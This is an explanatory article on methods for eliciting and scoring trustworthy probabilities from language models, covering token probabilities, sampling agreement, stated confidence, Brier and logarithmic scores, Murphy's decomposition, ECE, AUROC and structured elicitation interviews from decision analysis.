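# Methods for eliciting trustworthy probabilities from language models

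## What a language model's probability is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It uses those probabilities to choose what to write, but the finished answer normally doesn't include them, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. Eliciting a probability from a model means getting a number from it for how likely it is that an answer is correct or that an event will happen. The number matters most to an overseer, the person or system that decides whether to accept, check or stop what a model does. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them attaches low confidence to its mistakes.

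The tools for judging probabilities are older than language models. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, comes from a 1950 paper in a meteorological journal. Language models add a difficulty that weather services never had, because several different numbers could each be called "the model's probability".

### From tokens to answers

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. They form the next-token distribution. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

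$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens.

The software usually samples the next token, meaning it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For three candidate tokens, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are unchanged at temperature 1 and become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. Near zero, the software picks the most probable token every time. The share of repeated answers that agree therefore depends partly on the temperature setting, which is unrelated to the question.

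The meaning of a model's probabilities also depends on its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, and a perfect model would reproduce the frequencies of that text. In post-training, developers first show the model examples of good responses to instructions, then adjust it with rewards, which may come from human preferences or from tasks that a program can grade. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that a reward attaches to a single response and not to a distribution over responses. A model gets the most reward by putting all the probability on the best response, although in practice developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model.

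Many current systems are reasoning models, which post-training has taught to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 among the models that become more capable by using more computation at this stage. The token probabilities of the final answer depend on the reasoning the model has already written. If that reasoning concludes that the answer is a particular city, the model will give the city's name a very high probability, even if the reasoning was weak.

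### One question, several probabilities

Mongolia's capital has more than one English spelling. Suppose a model is asked to name the city and gives the text "Ulaanbaatar" a probability of 0.54 and "Ulan Bator" 0.32. Other spellings, and full sentences that name the city, get another 0.12, and answers that name the wrong city get the remaining 0.02.

The figure 0.54 is correct as the probability that the model will write a certain text, but far too low as a measure of how strongly the model favours the correct city, because 98% of the probability goes to texts that name it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect, in which strings that mean the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed supply of probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the total probability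 of all an answer's synonyms minus the probability of the one string under study, which is 0.44 here.

The split between wordings is also unstable. In a medical illustration by Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, one prompt gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. A reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The favourite phrase has changed and the total for an urgent case is still 0.60. (Real models are not always so obliging; the total can move too.)

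Adding up the probabilities of the different spellings solves only part of the problem. The 0.98 for Mongolia's capital is how often the model would name that city, which is still not the probability that its answer is right. Correctness depends on both the particular answer and the rule for marking it. A human marker will probably accept "Ulan Bator", but a program that requires an exact match with "Ulaanbaatar" will reject it.

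By contrast, an event has a probability whether or not the model gives an answer. Suppose the question is which city will be Mongolia's capital in 2050, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.95 for Ulaanbaatar. To be right as often as possible, a model should name Ulaanbaatar every time. It would then generate that answer with probability 1, although the event's probability is 0.95. If it named another city, that answer would have at most a 0.05 probability of being right, but the probability that Ulaanbaatar will be the capital would still be 0.95.

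Wagner and Abend base their argument on the differences between three distributions: the text that would naturally continue a prompt, the responses a model should give to a question, and events in the world. A small change in the prompt can change which distribution applies. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows those words in ordinary text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, because "are" is the best answer. Continuation probabilities can also be a misleading guide to events, because people do not write down everything they see. For example, language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

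Wagner and Abend conclude from this that much of what researchers call overconfidence in token probabilities is a category error, because nobody should have expected the probability of a response to equal its chance of being right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the same facts as damage from post-training. They find that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training worsens calibration even while accuracy improves. The two readings differ over what token probabilities were meant to measure, but under either one, an overseer needs to check a post-trained model's token probabilities against known answers before reading them as chances of being right. Even if they were never meant to measure correctness, they can still be informative if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

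### Three ways to get a number

The most direct method is to read token probabilities. An overseer can take the probability of the answer itself, or put a proposed answer back to the model and ask whether it is true. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the true-or-false version and computes confidence as $P(\text{True}) / (P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False}))$ at the first token of the reply, so different spellings of the answer don't compete for probability. Both versions require access to the token probabilities, usually provided as logarithms called "logprobs", and that access is shrinking. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs setting whenever the model reasons before it answers, and developers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models, the logprobs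 field is always empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google announced logprobs for Gemini models on its Vertex AI service in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), but a developer has since reported, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that they work on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. An overseer can always read the probabilities of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run.

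An overseer can measure sampling agreement without seeing the model's probabilities, by asking the same question several times and counting how often the same answer comes back. Seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. The method requires repeated calls with some randomness, and each call adds to the cost. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, drew four answers per question, at four times the cost of one. Providers have restricted control over this method too. Anthropic's interface returns one answer per call and, on Claude 4.7 and later, rejects any temperature below 1. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* to omit the sampling settings. An overseer can still repeat the call, but only with the randomness the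 provider has chosen.

Asking the model to state a probability requires only text, so it works with any chatbot. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, for example, uses the prompt "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." A looser variant infers confidence from hedging words such as "probably", and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it in the same category. Researchers call both methods verbalized confidence. Wagner and Abend favour an explicit report in principle, because a model that aims at accuracy has no reason to round its best guess up to certainty when asked for a probability. They concede that current models often report badly. The model also produces the number token by token, like any other text, and writing habits affect it. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had the open-weight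 model Qwen3-32B rate its answers on a set of film-review sentences, it used only eight different values, and more than half of its ratings were 95%.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a single stated number fairly summarizes what longer questioning of the model would reveal. It compares the number with an estimate of the model's belief inferred from many responses. For the best models, the single number gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full estimate, but for weak models it did much worse. The comparison measures how well the number predicts the model's other outputs, so it is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy.

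Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing its output). Commercial interfaces rarely allow this access. *Confidence over Time* (2026) adds that methods based on internals can be resource-intensive or need many labelled examples from the same subject area.

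### What the number is for

An overseer may use a probability to decide whether to accept an answer or send it for review. If there are a thousand answers and time to check only fifty, the overseer may only need them ranked from most to least doubtful. Forecasting requires the probability of an event itself, as does risk estimation, where the overseer may want to know how likely an action is to delete a customer's data. In a chain of automated steps, the probability can determine whether the system acts, requests human input or stops.

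When probabilities are used to order a queue, only their ranking matters, since halving every probability would leave the same fifty answers at the top. Estimating a risk also requires accurate values, because 1% and 5% may call for different decisions even if both sit at the same place in the ranking.

A weather forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning. These forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, because calibration means agreement between probabilities and frequencies, but they would not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. They would lack resolution, the degree to which a set of probabilities separates cases with different outcome rates. A second forecaster who says 10% on three days out of five and 60% on the other two, and is right about both rates, would be just as well calibrated and far more useful.

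A language model's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

An overseer who can collect known answers can correct poor calibration more easily than poor resolution. A third forecaster says 40% before every dry day and 60% before every wet one. These forecasts are badly calibrated, but they separate the days completely, so anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can learn to read 40% as "dry" and 60% as "wet". Fitting a function to do this, using cases with known outcomes, is called recalibration. It cannot help the forecaster who always says 30%, because every day would get the same new probability.

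### Missing knowledge and chance

A probability of 50% can reflect chance or missing knowledge, and the two can call for different responses. Before a fair coin is tossed, the 50% probability of heads reflects chance (aleatoric uncertainty), and reading more will not improve the estimate. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the outcome is fixed and the 50% reflects only missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), which looking at the coin would remove.

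Most factual questions put to a language model have a settled answer, so the uncertainty comes from missing information. Wagner and Abend use the question of when Mark Bils was born. A model may not have the date, but a search or a human checker could supply it. A forecast of next month's rain is uncertain partly because of missing information and partly because of chance, so better data would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

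The usual calibration measures don't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty, so an overseer can't tell from a calibrated 50% whether review is worthwhile. Checking the birth date can turn 50% into near certainty, but checking the coin toss wastes the checker's time, so it makes sense to act on the 50% or decline to act. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count ambiguity in a question as aleatoric, for instance when it has several valid answers. This uncertainty is irreducible only if the wording stays the same, and an overseer who wrote the question can often remove it by rewording.

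## Scoring probabilities: calibration and resolution

One outcome can't show whether a probability of 70% was right or wrong, because 70% allows for either outcome. Scoring therefore needs a set of cases whose outcomes the overseer knows, and it works the same way whichever method produced the probabilities. Below, $p_i$ is the probability given for case $i$, and the outcome $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was right (or the event happened) and 0 if not.

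### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The modern Brier score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is worst. A probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for every category, "rain" and "no rain" alike, so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure for yes-or-no questions.

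The paper was mainly concerned with forecasters who hedge, or "play the system", because working out which forecast will score well can be easier than working out the weather. If the penalty were the plain distance between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right would do best by claiming to be certain, since the expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

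Squaring the distance removes the incentive. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$

$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The report does not affect $q(1-q)$, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$, so the true probability is the single best report. A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that several intuitive rules are not strictly proper. Plain accuracy is proper, because no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% gets the same score for reporting 51% or 99%.

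Using a proper scoring rule matters even when nobody rewards the model for its score, because an overseer who uses an improper rule to choose between two elicitation methods may pick the one that produces worse probabilities.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. An answer given probability $p$ scores $-\ln p$ if it is right and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is wrong. This score is also strictly proper, but it has no upper limit. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at a probability of 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999 and infinite at 1, while the Brier penalties are 0.98, 0.998 and 1. A single wrong answer given 100% therefore makes the average infinite, even over a thousand questions. Language models sometimes write "100%", so analysts who use the logarithmic score usually cap the probabilities first,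 and the choice of cap largely determines the penalty for such a mistake.

The logarithmic score detects errors in small probabilities better than the Brier score does. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of deleting a customer's data and a model reports 0.1%. Understating the risk tenfold raises the expected Brier score by less than 1%, from 0.0099 to just under 0.0100, but raises the expected logarithmic score by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070.

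Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores in terms of decisions. An overseer who accepts an answer only when its probability is above some threshold has judged, perhaps without stating it, how much worse a wrong acceptance is than a needless check. Proper scores for yes-or-no questions amount to weighted averages of the losses from such decisions across all thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1. The Brier score is a sensible default for ordinary questions, where thresholds might lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.95. For rare and serious failures, an overseer should also compute the logarithmic score.

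### Murphy's decomposition

A poor Brier score can mean that the probabilities are badly calibrated or merely uninformative, and the score alone doesn't show which. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts that measure the two problems separately.

Put all the cases that received the same probability into one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ cases, all with probability $P_k$, and a share $\bar{o}_k$ of them turned out right. The algebra used for propriety, with $\bar{o}_k$ in place of $q$, gives the average penalty within the group:

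$$(P_k - \bar{o}_k)^2 + \bar{o}_k(1 - \bar{o}_k)$$

The second part is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. Averaged over all groups, it equals the total variance minus the variance between groups. Writing $\bar{o}$ for the base rate, the overall share of right answers, this gives

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

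Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is larger when the groups have very different success rates, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. It is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.09 when 90% are.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, replaces Murphy's long derivation with a comparison of three Brier scores, which gives each term a practical meaning. The first is the score of the forecasts as issued. The second is the score after replacing each forecast with the success rate of its group, which is the simplest form of recalibration. The third is the score from forecasting the base rate for every case. Reliability is the first score minus the second, or how much recalibration would lower the score. Resolution is the third minus the second, or how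 much the recalibrated forecasts improve on knowing only the base rate. Uncertainty is the third score.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score, not only squared error, splits into the same three terms, with a different measure of distance for each score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves the matching result for recalibration: the ideal relabelling removes the reliability term and leaves the other two unchanged.

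Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, interprets calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes and resolution as information content, and applies both to economic forecasts. Professional forecasts of US inflation and growth are much worse for the next quarter than for the current one. They show no sign of miscalibration for either quarter, so Pohle attributes the drop to lost resolution, which recalibration could not restore.

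### Two forecasters

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Forecaster A gives every answer a probability of 0.70. All the answers fall into one group with a success rate of 0.70, so reliability and resolution are both 0. A's Brier score therefore equals the uncertainty, $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

Forecaster B gives 0.95 to 50 of the answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.65 to the other 50, of which 25 are right. Both numbers are too high, since the true rates are 0.90 and 0.50. The terms are:

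$$\text{reliability} = 0.5(0.05)^2 + 0.5(0.15)^2 = 0.0125$$

$$\text{resolution} = 0.5(0.20)^2 + 0.5(0.20)^2 = 0.04$$

$$\text{BS} = 0.0125 - 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.1825$$

B has the better score despite being overconfident at both levels. An overseer with time to check 50 answers would check B's lower-confidence group and find 25 of the 30 mistakes. With A's numbers, the overseer could only pick 50 at random and would find about 15.

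Anyone who has seen these results can relabel B's levels as 0.90 and 0.50, which reduces its reliability to 0 and its Brier score to 0.17. No relabelling can improve A's score. In practice, the overseer should fit the new labels on one set of questions and test them on another.

Bröcker shows that a better-informed forecaster always has at least as much resolution, but adds that poor reliability can outweigh this advantage in the overall score. If B halved both numbers, to 0.475 and 0.325, resolution would still be 0.04, but the Brier score would rise to 0.276, well above A's.

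### When the terms do not add up

The decomposition is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are identical. Suppose an analyst puts all of B's forecasts into one group running from 0.5 to 1. The average forecast is 0.80 and the success rate is 0.70, so reliability is 0.01, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.21. These add up to 0.22, but B's actual score is 0.1825. The grouping discards the useful distinction between forecasts of 0.95 and 0.65.

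Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, identified two missing terms. The variance of the forecasts within each group adds to the score, and twice their covariance with the outcomes reduces it. For B in a single group these terms are 0.0225 and 0.06, and $0.22 + 0.0225 - 0.06$ is 0.1825 again. In their test on 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the three standard terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score with few groups. With finer groups the discrepancy can be negligible. For the AI forecasting agents in *Foresight Arena* (2026), each with 350 predictions in ten groups, it is at most about 0.002.

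The problem hardly arises for stated probabilities, because models tend to reuse a few round numbers and the analyst can group by exact value. Agreement among ten sampled answers also takes few values. Token probabilities are almost all different, so the analyst has to group them into ranges. Siegert suggests computing the terms as differences between Brier scores, which always add up exactly. This method puts any leftover into reliability, whereas Stephenson and colleagues would put it into resolution. Published terms may differ slightly for this reason alone.

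### ECE, AUROC and the reliability diagram

Research on language models more often reports expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten or fifteen ranges of equal width, and averages the gap between mean confidence $\bar{p}_k$ and success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left|\bar{p}_k - \bar{o}_k\right|$$

ECE corresponds to the reliability term, with absolute gaps in place of squared ones, but has no counterpart to resolution. A's ECE is 0 and B's is $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.10$, so an overseer who chose by ECE would choose A, even though A's probabilities cannot be used to identify any mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) warn about this weakness, and *CALIBER* reports AUROC and the Brier score next to ECE for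 that reason. The same reversal occurs with real models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), sampling agreement had a worse ECE than stated probabilities but twice the resolution and a better Brier score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) notes that this is the same quantity as the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, an older test of whether one set of numbers tends to exceed another. B's answers form $70 \times 30 = 2{,}100$ pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 1,125 of them and ties in 850, so B's AUROC is $(1{,}125 + 425)/2{,}100$, or about 0.74. All of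 A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| | A | B | B relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.1825 | 0.17 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.611 | 0.543 | 0.509 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

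AUROC is the common measure closest to resolution, but the two can diverge. If B assigned 0.65 to the better group and 0.95 to the worse one, resolution would still be 0.04, because it measures only how far apart the groups' outcome rates are. AUROC would drop to 0.26 because the ranking is reversed. AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the probability values, so it suits ordering a review queue but not estimating a risk.

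A reliability diagram displays both of Murphy's main terms. Each group is a point, with its average forecast on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated. The reliability term is the squared vertical distance from the diagonal, averaged over cases. Resolution is the same average, measured from a horizontal line at the base rate. A is one point at (0.70, 0.70), where the two lines cross. B has points at (0.95, 0.90) and (0.65, 0.50), both below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The diagram should also show how many cases each point represents. Brier observed that a close match between forecast and observed rates doesn't show that the forecasts are useful unless we also know how often the forecaster used each level, and that forecasts near 0 and 1 are generally the most useful.

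### Few cases and arbitrary groups

All the grouped measures are sensitive to chance. If ten answers each have exactly a 70% chance of being right, the observed share of right answers will differ from 0.70 by 0.11 on average. The average gap falls to 0.037 with 100 answers and 0.012 with 1,000. A perfectly calibrated model with forecasts near 0.7 and ten answers per group will therefore show an ECE of about 0.11 by chance alone, slightly worse than B's.

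*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate overstates the error of the grouped forecasts by an amount that may differ between models, so the bias may not cancel when an analyst compares two of them. The paper corrects for this by simulating how large a gap chance alone would produce in each group and subtracting it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends such a corrected estimate for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests that use the uncorrected one reject well-calibrated models too often. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative.

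Chance inflates resolution too, because small groups differ in their success rates even when the answers don't differ in difficulty. In the extreme case where every forecast is unique, each group contains a single answer, so its success rate is 0 or 1. The reliability term then equals the whole Brier score, and resolution equals uncertainty, however good the forecaster is.

Groups that are too wide cause the opposite error, an ECE that is too low. If B had said 0.80 for the better answers and 0.60 for the worse ones, each level would be off by 0.10, one too low and the other too high. ECE would be 0.10 with two groups, but 0 with a single group because the errors cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that ECE can be above or below the true calibration error, and that the best number of groups grows with the number of cases. In *Information-theoretic Generalization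 Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number grows with the cube root of the sample size. Even with that many groups, the bound on the bias shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes eight times as many questions.

The choice of groups can change the reliability term considerably. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (Foulley, 2021) decomposes the Brier score for the same 384 forecasts of Champions League home wins under several groupings. The reliability term was 0.0035 with ranges of fixed width, 0.0030 with groups of equal size, and 0.0116 with isotonic regression, which chooses the groups from the data. The Brier score was 0.1849 throughout, since calculating it doesn't require groups.

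That is a good reason to report the Brier score first and use its parts for diagnosis. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 300 questions per task, where groups fine enough to be useful would have held only five or six cases each. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the groups with a fitted recalibration function, which avoids arbitrary boundaries but makes the result depend on how well the function fits. Any report of ECE should give the number of groups and the number of cases in each.

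### Different questions, different base rates

Foulley's forecasts are much better for home wins than for draws, even though both sets have a Brier score of 0.1849. Resolution, with fixed ranges, is 0.0644 for home wins against 0.0036 for draws, and AUROC is 0.80 against 0.62. The draw forecasts score as well almost entirely because draws are less common. Home wins happened in 43% of matches and draws in 25%, so uncertainty is 0.2458 for home wins and 0.1875 for draws.

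Gneiting and Raftery state as a general rule that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. AUROC is less affected by differences between sets. Prati and Johari show that it doesn't depend on the base rate (the share of answers that are right), as long as the confidence scores for right answers and for wrong answers each keep the same distribution.

Giving models the same questions is enough to make their Brier scores comparable when they forecast events, because the outcomes, and therefore the uncertainty term, are the same for every model, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) points out. But when each model rates its own answers, the outcomes depend on which answers it got right. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and always says 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than B's, even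 though its probabilities don't distinguish its five mistakes from its correct answers. To compare elicitation methods, the overseer should apply them to the same answers from the same model.

A base-rate reference makes such cases visible. The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement over a forecaster who always gives the base rate:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{base rate}}}$$

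The skill score is 0.13 for B, 0.19 for B relabelled, and 0 for both A and the model that always gives 0.95. Foulley's forecasts have a skill of 25% for home wins and 1.4% for draws. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, although Murphy showed that for the Brier score the gain from hedging becomes negligible with many forecasts. Taking the base rate from earlier questions avoids this problem. It is also fairer, because no forecaster knows the final success rate beforehand.

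The overall base rate can be too easy a reference to beat. Siegert recommends comparing with whatever forecast the user would otherwise use. For forecasts of European summer temperatures, replacing the long-run average with a simple prediction from the previous year's temperature cut the measured resolution by almost half. The same problem arises when language models are scored on a mix of topics. B's two groups might be 50 arithmetic questions and 50 questions about obscure citations. A lookup table with one success rate per topic would then match B's relabelled score of 0.17 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within either topic. An overseer with questions from several subjects should use each subject's own base rate as the reference.

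### Missing numbers

A model asked to state a probability sometimes gives an answer that the scoring program can't read, and many programs drop such answers without reporting it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that these failures can be concentrated in particular prompt wordings. Averaged over wordings, the share of readable answers looked moderate, at 0.6 to 0.7, while the ECE calculation silently left out roughly 20–25% of the outputs. The paper therefore reports the share separately for every combination of model, data set and wording.

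Dropping answers can improve a score. Suppose 20 of B's 50 harder answers have no readable number, and half of those 20 are right, as in the rest of that group. Scoring only the remaining 80 answers lowers B's Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16, even though B's probabilities are no better, because the remaining questions are easier on average.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, compares two models only on questions for which both gave a usable number. Filling the gaps with 0, 0.5 or the model's average forecast would each bias the comparison in a different direction. Restricting the comparison can exclude many cases. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, each of three confidence measures was available for between 1,166 and 2,451 cases, but only 842 cases had all three. The resulting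 score also doesn't account for unreadable answers, which an overseer will still encounter in use, so their share should be reported with the score.

### Paired differences

With the same questions on both sides, the most informative comparison is the average difference in penalty, question by question:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(p_i^A - o_i)^2 - (p_i^B - o_i)^2\right]$$

For A and B, $\Delta = 0.21 - 0.1825 = 0.0275$. A bootstrap estimates how much of this difference could be luck. The analyst draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates $\Delta$. After thousands of repetitions (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses 10,000), the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

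For A and B that interval runs from about 0.004 to about 0.05, so B's advantage is probably real but could be very small. Much of the width comes from the five wrong answers to which B gave 0.95, because one resample may contain two of them and another nine. If A and B had scored the same averages on two separate sets of 100 questions, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.09, and the overseer could not tell which was better. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Outcomes of questions about the same document or event tend to be correlated, so the analyst should resample whole documents or events. Treating the questions as independent would make the interval too narrow.

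## Defining the question before asking for a number

Every score in the previous section compares a probability with an outcome coded 0 or 1, but some questions, such as "Is this code change safe?", never produce an outcome. Suppose a change passes its tests, runs for a month without trouble and then turns out to contain a security hole. One reviewer would say it was never safe, while another would say it was safe for as long as anyone needed it to be. If a model answers 90%, nobody can check whether that was a good estimate.

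Decision analysts faced this problem decades before language models, when they needed probabilities from engineers, military planners and sales managers. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes the practice of a group at the Stanford Research Institute, and *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) explains the group's interview step by step. A typical interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes. In about half of interviews, the preparation took longer than getting the numbers.

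### The five stages of an interview

The manual calls the stages motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. Much of the work in these stages is meant to counter bias, which here means a gap between what experts say and what they know.

Motivating deals with experts who have something to gain from a particular answer. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprinted an earlier version of the 1975 paper, which gives the example of a sales manager who forecasts low so that actual sales will look good. The interviewer asks openly what the expert stands to gain or lose, and explains that a probability, unlike a sales target, is not a commitment. Little of this transfers to a language model. Its training may have rewarded some kinds of answer over others, but discussing incentives with the model won't remove the effect.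 The overseer can at least avoid indicating in the prompt which answer would get the work accepted.

In the structuring stage, the interviewer and the expert deal with unstated assumptions by agreeing on what the quantity is, what it depends on and which units to use. If sales of a new product depend mainly on whether a competitor launches one too, the manual advises asking for a separate probability for each case, because people are bad at combining uncertainties in their heads. This stage applies fully to language models, and it matters more for them. An expert can ask the interviewer what an ambiguous question means, but a model that gets a single prompt will often settle on one meaning and answer. To check for ambiguity, the overseer can have the model restate the question in twenty fresh calls. If the restatements differ in substance, the wording needs more work.

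Conditioning is meant to counter overconfidence and anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little. E. C. Capen of the oil company ARCO measured overconfidence in a 1976 paper that Howard and Matheson also reprinted. More than 1,200 people at meetings of a petroleum engineers' society gave ranges for ten quantities, such as the length of the Amazon. Capen asked some groups for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the truth, and others for ranges with a lower chance, down to 30%. On average the truth fell outside about 68% of the ranges, whatever percentage Capen had asked for.

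To widen such ranges, the interviewer asks the expert to imagine that an extreme outcome has already happened and to explain how it came about. If the expert has a plan to defend, the interviewer asks for a list of everything that could go wrong, because people tend to dismiss many small risks that add up to a large one. If one striking piece of evidence has impressed the expert, the interviewer first asks how similar cases usually turn out. A prompt can include all of these requests, but researchers have to measure whether they reduce a model's overconfidence.

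Unlike a person being interviewed, a model has no memory of earlier calls when it starts a fresh one, so an estimate from one call can't anchor the next. Within a call, however, the model may copy any number in the prompt, even one that only illustrates the format of the reply. The overseer can test for this by changing the number and checking whether the answers change with it.

In the encoding stage the expert gives probabilities, usually using a probability wheel, a disk with an adjustable orange sector. The expert says whether the event or a spin landing on orange is more likely, and the interviewer adjusts the sector until the two seem equally likely. Staël von Holstein and Matheson prefer the wheel because most people have trouble giving direct numbers, and many who like giving them turn out to have little confidence in them. The interviewer also moves between questions in no particular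 order and hides the plotted answers, so that the expert doesn't fit new answers to old ones. A language model can give a number without a wheel, although the wording and scale of the request affect the number. Asking each question in a separate call keeps earlier answers out of the model's view, so they don't need to be hidden.

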